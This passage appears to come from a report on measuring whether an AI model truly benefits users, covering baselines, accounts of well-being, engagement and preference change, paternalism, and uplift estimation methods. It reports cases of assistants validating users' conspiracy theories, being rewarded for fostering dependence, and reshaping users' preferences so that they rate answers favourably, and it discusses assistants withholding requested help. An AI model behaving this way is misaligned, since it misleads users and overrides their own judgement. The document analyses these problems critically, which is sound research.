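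Predicted acceptance did worse at choosing which suggestion to show. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and scored every opening fragment of each solution, from the first word or symbol to the full solution. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the highest-scoring fragment was often very short. For more than 60 problems it ended within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single word or symbol. People are more likely to accept one correct word than seven correct lines, but the word saves much less time. The programmer's time without help is the same for every fragment, so the baseline cancels again and the error comes from rewarding acceptance instead of time saved.

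Comparing ratings of single answers across prompts raises the baseline problem. Someone who asks for a birthday message may approve of almost any answer, while someone in a legal dispute may approve of very few. A developer who judges an assistant by its average thumbs-up rate may therefore mistake an increase in requests for birthday messages for an improvement in the assistant.

Choosing training examples from a large pool of answers also involves comparing answers to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models that differed only in whether they learned each prompt's average rating or just the differences between its answers. At the larger of two model sizes, the models that learned just the differences ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better, putting 76.1% of pairs in the right order, against 75.3% for the others. But when each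 model picked the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the answers picked by the difference-only models had ratings about 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also adjusted the scores of six existing reward models by subtracting the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, yet the ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtracted averages must therefore have contained some information, even in the three models trained only on comparisons. Presumably this is because a single network scores every prompt and applies what it has learned from one to another. Sun and colleagues suggest having raters compare answers to different prompts, which would train the model more directly to score all prompts on the same scale.

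Subtracting a baseline can still be useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wanted answers with high ratings, and the raw scores helped to find prompts where most answers were good. Those prompts resemble what marketers call "sure things", the customers who would buy without any advertising. A developer who wants to know where the assistant makes the most difference should subtract a baseline, ideally the outcome without any answer.

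Dividing effort between users closely resembles the marketer's original problem. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) describes a system that predicts how much each query would gain from extra computation and gives more to those with the largest predicted gains. If a model already answers a query correctly 95% of the time, more computation can add at most five percentage points, and on a query far beyond the model's ability it may add nothing. In tests on programming, maths and chat, the system either reached the same quality with less computation or gave better answers with the same amount. It measures gains against an answer produced with less computation. A service that rations something scarcer, such as an hour with a human expert, would need to know how people fare without it.

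The baseline also stops cancelling when an answer changes what people can later do alone. Suppose two students can each solve 50% of this week's problems alone. An assistant gives the first student full solutions and the second hints, and they get 90% and 70% right, respectively. A week later, the first student can solve 35% of new problems alone and the second 65%. If the assistant then brings both up to 90%, its uplift that week is 55 points for the first student and 25 for the second. A developer who measured uplift from what each student could do alone that week would be rewarding the assistant for making students dependent on it. To avoid this, the developer would have to compare each student's results with how that student would have done if they had never used the assistant.

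Claims that satisfied users prove an assistant useful also need a baseline. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to return. A ten-percentage-point increase in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. They adjusted for some differences between users, such as how many messages they sent on the first day, but people who enjoy chatbots will tend to leave hearts and come back. People can also come back without having benefited. In the deposit example, a company whose assistant always gave answer A could truthfully report that 85% of its users approved, even though its users were ten percentage points less likely to get their money back than if they had never asked.

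## What counts as benefit, and compared with what

Benefit was easy to define in the deposit example because people wanted their money back and either got it or didn't. Most requests to an assistant are less clear-cut. A developer who wants to measure benefit has to decide what to record and what to compare it with, and either decision can change whether an answer counts as helpful or harmful.

### Five accounts of benefit

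A student asks an assistant for help with a calculus problem that is due tonight, and the assistant writes out the full solution. A novelist asks whether her manuscript is ready to send to agents, and the assistant tells her it isn't, because the middle third drags. A saver could compare pension funds himself but finds it dull, so he asks the assistant to pick one, knowing exactly what he is delegating.

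Whether each of them benefited depends on what "benefit" means. The table lists possible meanings, from the closest to an immediate rating to the furthest from it.

| Account of benefit | Student gets the solution | Novelist hears the truth | Saver delegates the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in hindsight | Yes after the homework mark, perhaps not after the exam | Probably, once it hurts less | Yes, unless the fund does badly |
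| What the person would want if informed | Not if it costs her the exam | Probably, if she wants to be published | Yes, unless some fact would change his mind |
| Achieving a stated goal | Yes if the goal is to hand in the homework | Yes if the goal is to be published | Yes |
| Experienced well-being | Relief tonight, perhaps stress later | Not if she would never have found out | Yes, he avoids a dull evening |
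| Goods that count whether or not people want them | No, she learns little | Yes, even if it only hurts | Disputed |

Asking people again later is the smallest change to current practice, but their answers depend on luck and on when the developer asks. The saver may blame a sensible choice for losses caused by a bad year on the stock market.

Memory is unreliable too. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than what came before, and the half who had it rated the procedure better afterwards. People seem to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

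Some people never learn that an answer misled them. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude users took up conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the assistant had validated. Many seem to have acted on these beliefs, for example by ending relationships. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so they would probably have rated the answers favourably in hindsight.

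Philosophers who think well-being consists in getting what we want also have to account for desires based on mistakes. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes someone who craves cherry pie, not knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual fix is to count what a person would want if they knew, and vividly appreciated, all the facts. By that standard, the student might have wanted hints.

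Defining benefit as what a person would want if fully informed works less well for people who would rather not hear the truth, because someone who already knows every fact can't wish to be spared one. Some philosophers therefore ask what the informed person would want for their actual, ignorant self. Heathwood points out that the informed self might despise the ignorant one and wish it ill. Requiring the informed self to want only what is good for the person makes the definition circular.

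For a developer, the bigger problem is that nobody can observe what people would want if they were informed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that assistants could learn to tell fleeting wants from values that users would endorse on reflection, but it leaves open how to distinguish real help with that reflection from subtle manipulation.

Stated goals are easier to check. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains chatbots on ratings given after a simulated outcome. It scores a shopper's result at 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that fails the shopper's requirement, and up to 1 for one that meets it, depending on the price. But people often state a goal that they want only as a means to something else. Heathwood's example is a skier who hopes for snow in the mountains but then has to cancel her trip, so she gains nothing when it snows. Similarly, the student may gain nothing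 from finishing her homework if she wanted to finish it only to pass the course, and she fails.

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight something has in a person's choices, which is what a reward model estimates. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant something is while it lasts. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses, so an observer could never tell from his choices that one of them hurts him.

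People with normal memories also misjudge what will make them happy. They underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, according to *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005). A rater who imagines how some advice will turn out may make the same errors.

A developer could instead ask people at intervals how they feel and add up the results. That measure would favour flattering the novelist if she never sends her manuscript to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the best-known objection, Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give anyone plugged into it the experience of writing a great novel. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things as well as to feel that we are doing them.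 Kahneman and colleagues recommend their measure only where someone has separately judged that experience is a relevant criterion.

Other philosophers hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Critics call this view elitist, and one compromise counts such goods only when the person also wants or enjoys them. Some philosophers include autonomy among these goods, meaning living one's life in an informed and reflective way. The saver may be giving up a little autonomy, or he may be exercising it by deciding what deserves his attention.

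For most everyday requests, the user's stated goal is probably the most practical measure of benefit, because the user chose it and the developer can check whether it was met. It works best when the developer also considers why the user had that goal, as with the student's exam.

### Users who keep consuming what they don't value

Companies often track what users do instead of deciding what counts as benefit, and assume that users who stay longer are getting something they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish the crisps and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

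Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through a stream of posts or videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants more.
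- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.

On average, the reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which have no value and cost W each. So:

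benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8, more moreish content has the following effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

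Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when p is about 0.91, and the benefit there is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the benefit is always zero where sessions are longest if only moreishness changes. A company that tracked only session length would see it rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

Longer sessions can also reflect greater benefit. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session doubles to 10 items and the benefit doubles to 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p rises from 0 to about 0.83, the session also doubles, but the benefit falls to 5. The company can't distinguish these cases by session length alone. Sessions can also grow because users take longer to get what they came for, as when they watch a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over several messages might have the same effect.

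Companies can survey users about how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. They shouldn't simply minimise the difference, because keeping users away altogether would also reduce it. The model is purely theoretical, so it can explain why engagement and benefit might diverge but not how often they do.

### When the answer changes the person who judges it

The user in this model wants the same things throughout, but real people's preferences change, and an assistant can help to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget those instructions and order fast food.

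Suppose the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. When she made her original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome, but a satisfaction survey would only measure how she feels afterward.

Carroll and colleagues put numbers on a simpler case, in which an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, each one is worth −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each one at +100. If the assistant shows him three, the total depends on whose preferences the developer uses:

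| Preferences used to score the three showings | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at the time of each showing | +100 |
| Bob's preferences at the end | +300 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find a problem with every one. If the assistant is judged by the preferences a person ends up with, it gets credit for any change that leaves them pleased. Standard preference training comes close to this, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Ratings given in hindsight have the same weakness.

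Using the original preferences can prevent people from growing. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Using the original preferences can also make people miserable. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it.

A third option is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the assistant. This allows for ordinary growth, but gives the assistant no credit for helping people grow in ways they otherwise wouldn't have.

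Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that lets the assistant influence someone only if the result is at least as good as the system not existing, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. The rule might well also block good teaching if the student starts out hating the subject.

More data about Bob wouldn't settle the matter. Suppose the assistant instead encourages him to exercise, which he dreads until he gets fit and starts to enjoy it. The numbers could be the same, but most people would probably side with the later Bob. Developers can at least record what people want before and after they use an assistant, and look more closely when the two differ.

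### Choosing the baseline

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and concede that this baseline is hard to determine in practice. The baseline for benefit is also hard to determine, because people who get no answer from an assistant often look for help elsewhere.

In the deposit example, 50% of people got their money back with no answer, and 60% did with answer B, which listed the documents to send. Suppose that without the assistant, half of these people would have handled the dispute alone, 40% would have searched the web and 10% would have seen a tenants' adviser. The 50% could then be an average of quite different success rates:

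| Compared with | Success rate | Uplift of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Handling it alone | 40% | +20 points |
| Searching the web | 55% | +5 points |
| Asking another model | 65% | −5 points |
| Seeing a tenants' adviser | 80% | −20 points |
| What people would actually have done | 50% | +10 points |

Whether an answer helps or harms depends on what it is compared with. Answer B raises success by 10 points on average, but lowers it by 20 points for people who would otherwise have seen an adviser. The choice of baseline doesn't change the ranking of answers A and B, but it matters for deciding whether to offer the assistant, and to whom.

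The right baseline depends on the decision. If a city is considering replacing its advisers with a chatbot, the baseline is the advisers. For someone who can't afford an adviser or get an appointment, the baseline is whatever they would do without the chatbot. Comparing a model with its predecessor helps in choosing between them, but it can hide a failure of both. If an older model's answers led to success 35% of the time, a new model that always gave answer A would be an improvement of 5 percentage points, but people would still do better not to ask it.

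Another possible baseline is a conversation with the same assistant about something else. Suppose people rate their mood at 5.5 out of 10 on an ordinary evening, 6.3 after chatting with an assistant about films and 6.5 after asking it for advice about a break-up. The conversation about the break-up improved their mood by one point, but the advice accounts for only about 0.2 of that. Drug trials use placebos for a similar reason. This comparison helps show whether the advice is any good, but it would understate how much the assistant helps someone who otherwise has nobody to talk to.

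### How an assistant can gain by lowering the baseline

Suppose so many tenants turn to the assistant that the advice centre closes. The 10% who would have gone there now have to handle their disputes alone, with a 40% chance of success instead of 80%. The average success rate without the assistant falls from 50% to 46%. The uplift of answer B therefore rises from 10 points to 14, even though the answer is no better than before, because people's alternatives are worse.

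The same thing happens in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In the example above, with p at 0.8, a session is worth 6. If the value of the user's other activities falls by half, perhaps because they have lost touch with friends, the same session is worth 10.5.

An assistant can also make people less able to manage without it. In the earlier example, two students both started at 50%, and the one given solutions ended up at 35% unaided while the one given hints ended up at 65%. Suppose both would have reached 60% through ordinary lessons without the assistant.

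| 90% with help, compared with | Student given solutions | Student given hints |
|---|---|---|
| What the student can now do alone | +55 points | +25 points |
| What the student could do alone at the start | +40 points | +40 points |
| What the student could do by now without ever having used the assistant | +30 points | +30 points |

The first row is the measure that rewards dependence. The assistant can't gain by making the student dependent within a single conversation, because nothing it writes can change what the student could do beforehand. The incentive appears when training rewards results over many conversations and lets the baseline change.

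Fixing the baseline at each student's starting ability removes that incentive and takes only one test at the start. But the measured benefit then includes the 10 points that both students would have gained from their lessons without the assistant. For people whose abilities are declining anyway, such as patients with dementia, a loss the assistant didn't cause is counted as harm from the assistant. Comparing users with similar people who never had the assistant avoids both errors, though the developer then needs such a group.

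Neither remedy rewards the assistant for teaching, because both students score 90% with help. The developer has to test the students without help to see the difference, as trials of skill loss do. The student who got solutions then scores 25 points below the 60% both would have reached anyway, and the student who got hints scores 5 points above it.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgment. The saver may lose little by never learning to compare pension funds if he can still get good advice when he needs it. A student who will have to sit an exam without the assistant may lose more by not learning the material.

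### The paternalism objection

A developer who trains an assistant on measured benefit may end up overruling its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests defining paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. Suppose the student asks for a solution and gets hints, because the developer's data suggest that hints are better for students. She never agreed to this, and she may not realise that the assistant is holding the solution back. A seat belt law is at least public, and voters can try to change it.

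The developer may also be wrong about the student. She might be taking calculus as a formality, with a sick child at home and two other deadlines that night. She knows this but the developer doesn't, and its data describe the average student. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification under which it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken" to withhold help on the assumption that people can't handle it. Under the specification, the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice, since users have to live with the consequences.

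Some philosophers would object even if the developer were right. John Stuart Mill thought that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. On a Kantian view, denying a competent adult the right to make her own decisions treats her as a mere means to her own good. If being treated as an independent person is part of what makes a life go well, an assistant could improve everything the developer measures and still leave a user worse off.

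A thumbs-up is a crude signal, but it is the user's own judgement. Replacing it with a company's measure of welfare would take away one of the few ways users can influence how the assistant behaves, and impose one idea of a good life on millions of people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and leaves the question open. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They also acknowledge that the high ratings for conversations they flagged might reflect users' real desire to defer to the AI.

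This is a strong objection to letting developers decide what is good for people, but it doesn't rule out measuring benefit. If a tenant says she wants her deposit back and agrees to report whether she got it, the developer is measuring benefit by her own goal and with her consent. The assistant can tell her that lawsuit threats tend to backfire and still write the threatening letter if she wants it, which leaves the decision to her. Holding a view about well-being also doesn't commit anyone to enforcing it. A developer can believe that hints would be better for the student and also that she is entitled to the solution.

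Training on approval isn't neutral either. The tenant sees the threatening letter first because other people liked it, and she never agreed to that. Defenders of "nudges", which steer choices without removing options, similarly point out that some food in a cafeteria has to go at eye level, so whoever arranges the counter will influence what people eat.

The reply is weaker when people haven't said what they want, which is probably most of the time. The developer then has to guess, and the objection applies again. Even a sensible guess will be wrong for some people, such as a tenant who cares less about the money than about telling her landlord what she thinks of him. The assistant could ask her, but people might get tired of questions before every answer.

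Knowing what to do is harder when someone is in distress. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) says that overriding people's requests erodes their trust and may lead them to work around the restrictions, while going along with every request abandons a duty of care. It argues that existing methods mostly treat this as a choice between safety and autonomy and give little guidance on the options in between.

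Alice's case shows how measuring an outcome differs from enforcing it. She chose healthy eating as her goal, so a developer who records what she eats over the following year, with her permission, isn't overriding her. An assistant that refuses to order her fast food would be overriding what she wants now, although it could at least claim her earlier consent, because she asked it in advance to refuse. It could instead remind her of that request and then place the order.

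## Estimating effects from experiments and from logs

After choosing an outcome and a baseline, a developer still has to estimate the effect. Suppose 2,000 people take an online course and can use an assistant if they want to. Half are struggling and half are coping.

| | People | Use the assistant | Pass with it | Pass without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 1,000 | 800 | 50% | 30% |
| Coping | 1,000 | 200 | 90% | 80% |

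The assistant helps both groups, but only 58% of the people who use it pass, compared with 70% of those who don't. As in the earlier example of legal disputes, it looks harmful because most of its users were already struggling. The company can avoid this error by running an experiment. If it has only logs, meaning records of what people chose to do and how they did afterwards, it has to correct for the error in its analysis.

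### Average effects in an experiment

If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, about 70% of the people who get it pass (halfway between 50% and 90%), compared with about 55% of those who don't. The difference of 15 percentage points estimates the assistant's average effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimate will typically be off by about 2 points, so the company could be confident that the assistant helps without modeling who passes or why.

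The company could do the same within each group, and would get about 20 points for people who are struggling and 10 for those who are coping. The estimated gap between the groups is less precise and will typically be off by nearly 4 points. It would therefore take the company much longer to learn which group benefits more than to learn that the assistant helps.

Splitting people into groups also quickly stops working as traits are added. Twenty yes-or-no traits define more than a million kinds of people, most of which wouldn't appear in the trial. Analysts therefore use models that estimate effects for one kind of person partly from data on similar people.

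### Four ways to estimate who benefits

The simplest method is the two-model learner. The analyst fits one model to the people who got the treatment and another to those who didn't, then subtracts one prediction from the other:

uplift(x) = m1(x) − m0(x)

Here m1(x) is the predicted outcome with the treatment for someone with traits x, and m0(x) is the predicted outcome without it. Any prediction algorithm can estimate both. In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) found in simulations that this method works especially well when the effect is complicated and outcomes with and without treatment follow different patterns.

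The weakness of subtracting one model's predictions from the other's is that neither model is fitted to the difference itself. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, describe a typical case in which 1% of customers buy without a mailing and 1.1% buy with one. Both models then mainly capture what separates buyers from non-buyers, and may drop the traits that separate persuadable customers from the rest. Radcliffe and Surry demonstrated the problem on 64,000 simulated records. Without treatment, the average outcome ranged from 0 to about 50 depending on one trait, while the treatment effect ranged only from about 3 to 8 depending on another. The first trait dominated both models and gave them the same structure, so subtracting their predictions revealed little about how the effect varied.

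The single-model learner puts everyone into one model, with the treatment as one more input. The analyst predicts each person's outcome with the treatment switched on and again with it switched off:

uplift(x) = m(x, 1) − m(x, 0)

*Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces the idea of fitting a single model, with treatment as one of its inputs, partly to Victor Lo's 2002 work on "true lift". Because the model learns from everyone, it does well when the treatment has no effect on most people. But it may make little or no use of the treatment variable, as *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) points out, and the estimated uplift is then too close to zero. A plain linear model gives everyone the same uplift unless the analyst adds terms that let the effect vary with people's traits, as Lo did.

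A third approach, the transformed outcome, turns uplift into an ordinary prediction task. Write T = 1 for people who got the treatment, T = 0 for everyone else and e(x) for the propensity score, the probability of getting it. The analyst replaces each outcome Y with:

Y* = T × Y / e(x) − (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(x))

When a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, e(x) is 0.5, so Y* is +2 for a pass with the assistant, −2 for a pass without it and 0 for any fail. These values make no sense as effects on one person, but their average equals the average effect. In the struggling group, 25% of people get the assistant and pass, and 15% go without it and pass, so the average is 2 × 25% − 2 × 15% = 20 points, which is the true effect. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016) explain in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* that this equality holds for any set of traits, so a good prediction of Y* is also a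 good prediction of uplift.

But Y* is noisy. In the struggling group, it has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.25. Künzel and colleagues found that the method did poorly in their simulations.

They designed the X-learner for cases where one side has far more people than the other. In their illustration, a treatment adds exactly one point for everybody, but only ten people get it. The analyst can fit a detailed curve with jumps to the many untreated people, but only a straight line to the ten treated ones. Subtracting the curve from the line gives an effect that jumps about, although the true effect is constant. The X-learner avoids this in four steps:

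1. Fit m1 and m0, as in the two-model learner.
2. Estimate each person's effect by comparing what happened with a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. This is Y − m0(x) for a treated person and m1(x) − Y for an untreated one.
3. Fit one model to the estimated effects of the treated people and another to those of the untreated people.
4. Average the two models' predictions, usually with the propensity score as the weight:

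uplift(x) = e(x) × (estimate from untreated people) + (1 − e(x)) × (estimate from treated people)

A struggling person who passed with the assistant has an estimated effect of 1 − 0.3, or +0.7, and one who failed with it has an estimated effect of −0.3. Half of the struggling people with the assistant pass, so their average estimated effect is 0.2. The analyst can now fit a simple line to ten estimated effects. If few people get the treatment, e(x) is small and the result depends mostly on the effects estimated for treated people, which rely on the well-measured m0. Mistakes in the first step also carry over into the later ones. In the simulations, the X-learner was never the worst method, but the single-model learner usually beat it when the treatment had no effect.

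With a large trial and few traits, the choice of method may matter little. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed a Michigan experiment in which 38,218 registered voters received a mailing that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they had voted. The mailing raised turnout by 8 percentage points. The two-model, single-model and X-learners gave similar estimates, and the average effect was largest among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. In smaller samples simulated from the same trial, the X-learner did best and the two-model learner worst.

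Estimators have done less well on harder tests. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, ran 16 estimators on 43,200 datasets drawn from 12 real trials, after deliberately biasing who got the treatment. In 62% of cases, the estimates had larger errors than assuming that the treatment had no effect on anyone. A single-model learner performed best most often, on about a quarter of the datasets.

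Estimates of individual effects can be wrong even when the data come from randomised trials. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 methods to two trials of aspirin for stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the data used for fitting, patients whom a model predicted aspirin would harm did worse on it. This pattern disappeared among patients not used for fitting. Perhaps aspirin's effect varies little between stroke patients, but the models still predicted differences that did not hold up. A developer should probably trust an average effect, or effects for a few large groups, much more than an estimate for a single user.

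### Why ordinary accuracy can't grade an uplift model

An analyst can test an ordinary prediction model by comparing its predictions with what happened in fresh data. That doesn't work for uplift, because nobody's true uplift is in the data. Checking the predicted outcomes instead can be badly misleading. If 1% of customers buy, a model that predicts no sale for anyone is right 99% of the time but useless for targeting. In the course example, a model could predict very well who will pass, but ranking people by that prediction would put the coping group first, even though they gain the least.

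Analysts instead check whether people whom the model ranks highly really do gain more as a group. They take data from a randomised trial that the model has not seen, sort everyone by predicted uplift and work down the list. For the top k people, they calculate:

Qini(k) = treated successes − untreated successes × (treated people / untreated people)

The last factor rescales the untreated group to the size of the treated one. Plotting the result for every k gives the Qini curve. Suppose the company tests a model on 2,000 people from the course, with 500 treated and 500 untreated in each group. If the model ranks the struggling group first, the top half of the list contains 250 passes with the assistant and 150 without it, so the curve is at 100 extra passes. Ranking the coping group first would give 50 at that point, and a random order would give 75. All three curves end at 150, where everyone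 is included. The area between a model's curve and the straight line for random order measures how well the model ranks people.

According to *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of a blood pressure programme, a rising stretch of the curve marks people whom the treatment helps. A flat stretch marks "sure things", who do well with or without treatment, or "lost causes", who do badly either way. A falling stretch suggests "sleeping dogs", whom the treatment harms.

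Which model is better can depend on the budget. In an example from Radcliffe and Surry, contacting the 20% of customers ranked highest by one model produces 450 extra sales, compared with 380 for a second model, but the second does better once the company contacts more than 40%. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because *About evaluation metrics for contextual uplift modeling* (2021) found no single agreed definition of the curve.

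The Qini curve also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. Adding one to every prediction leaves the score unchanged, as Yu and Sun note, so a model can rank people perfectly and still be wrong about which of them the treatment harms.

A good ranking may still not meet a company's needs. Goldenberg, Albert and colleagues (2020), in *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints*, used a randomised trial with over 100 million visits to the travel site Booking.com. The transformed outcome did much better than in the simulations, scoring 0.912 on the area under the curve against 0.638 for the two-model learner. But the company wanted its promotion to pay for itself, and under that condition the transformed outcome could achieve only 39% of the effect of offering the promotion to everyone. A method that took costs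 into account scored lower, at 0.806, but achieved 80% of that effect.

### Correcting logs by weighting

Without an experiment, the company could compare people within each group, where it finds gains of 20 and 10 points, and average the two because the groups are the same size. That gives 15 points, the right answer. Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same figure in a way that also works with many traits. Each person counts in proportion to how unlikely they were to make the choice they made:

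mean Y(1) ≈ average of T × Y / e(x)

mean Y(0) ≈ average of (1 − T) × Y / (1 − e(x))

A struggling person who used the assistant had an 80% chance of using it, so they get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. A coping person who used it had a 20% chance, so they get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. They count for themselves and for four similar people who didn't use it.

| | Passes | Weight | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|
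| Struggling, used it | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Coping, used it | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| Struggling, didn't use it | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Coping, didn't use it | 640 | 1.25 | 800 |

The first two rows total 1,400 passes, or 70% of 2,000 people, and the last two total 1,100, or 55%. The difference is a gain of 15 points, compared with the apparent loss of 12. This is the average effect if everyone used the assistant. For the people who chose to use it, the average gain is 18 points, because most of them were struggling.

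*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) sets out several assumptions that the method needs. The most demanding is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same recorded traits, the choice to use the assistant is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Researchers can't check this assumption from the logs.

The logs can show whether there is overlap, which means that every kind of person has some chance of using the assistant and some chance of not using it. If every struggling person used it, the company would have no record of how such people do without it. Too little overlap also makes the estimate unreliable. If only two of the 1,000 coping people had used the assistant, each would stand in for 500 people, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether those two passed.

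As in an experiment, one person's use of the assistant must not affect anyone else's result. This assumption would fail if people shared the assistant's answers, or if the course passed a fixed number of candidates. The treatment should also be the same for everyone, which is doubtful if the company updates the assistant halfway through.

Weighting is safest when software chooses at random and records the probability of each choice, because the propensity scores are then known. When users choose for themselves, such as whether to rate an answer, the analyst has to estimate the scores.

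### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can correct logs by predicting outcomes or by weighting people, and either approach fails if its model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation combines them:

mean Y(1) ≈ average of [m1(x) + T × (Y − m1(x)) / e(x)]

mean Y(0) ≈ average of [m0(x) + (1 − T) × (Y − m0(x)) / (1 − e(x))]

The formula starts with a predicted outcome for everyone. It then adds a correction based on the prediction errors for people whose outcomes are known, weighting those errors to represent the whole group.

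Suppose the outcome model ignores whether people are struggling and predicts a 58% pass rate with the assistant for both groups. Among struggling users, it predicted 464 passes and 400 occurred, an error of −64. Among coping users, it predicted 116 and 180 occurred, an error of +64. Weighting these errors by 1.25 and 5 gives −80 and +320, a net 240 extra passes. Across 2,000 people, that adds 12 percentage points, raising the estimate from 58% to the correct 70%.

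Now suppose the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong. The prediction errors then average zero within each group, so multiplying them by the wrong weights still gives zero. The table shows the estimated effect in all four cases, where the poor outcome model ignores the groups and the poor propensity scores are 50% for everyone:

| | Right propensity scores | Poor propensity scores |
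|---|---|---|
| Right outcome model | +15 points | +15 points |
| Poor outcome model | +15 points | −12 points |

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows why one correct model is enough. The bias in each estimated mean is the average of the error in the predicted outcome multiplied by the relative error in the propensity score, so it is zero if either model is correct. If the predictions are off by 10 points and the scores by 10%, the bias is about 1 point. In the paper's tests on nine public datasets, the combined method was also less noisy than weighting alone.

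In practice, both models in a doubly robust estimator are usually somewhat wrong. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, compared several methods and found none that beat ordinary regression. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, had expected doubly robust methods to do better, and suggested that they might where traits interact more strongly. Yu and Sun found that estimators with related theoretical guarantees performed best only 30% of the time. Double robustness therefore seems useful as protection against one bad model, but errors in both remain a concern.

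### How an unrecorded trait spoils the correction

None of these corrections can adjust for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the assistant has no effect on whether people pass the course, but determined people are more likely both to pass and to try the assistant. People who try it will then pass more often than those who don't, even though it didn't help them.

| | Determined, among users | Determined, among non-users | Pass if determined | Pass if not |
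|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 60% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Coping | 80% | 40% | 95% | 70% |

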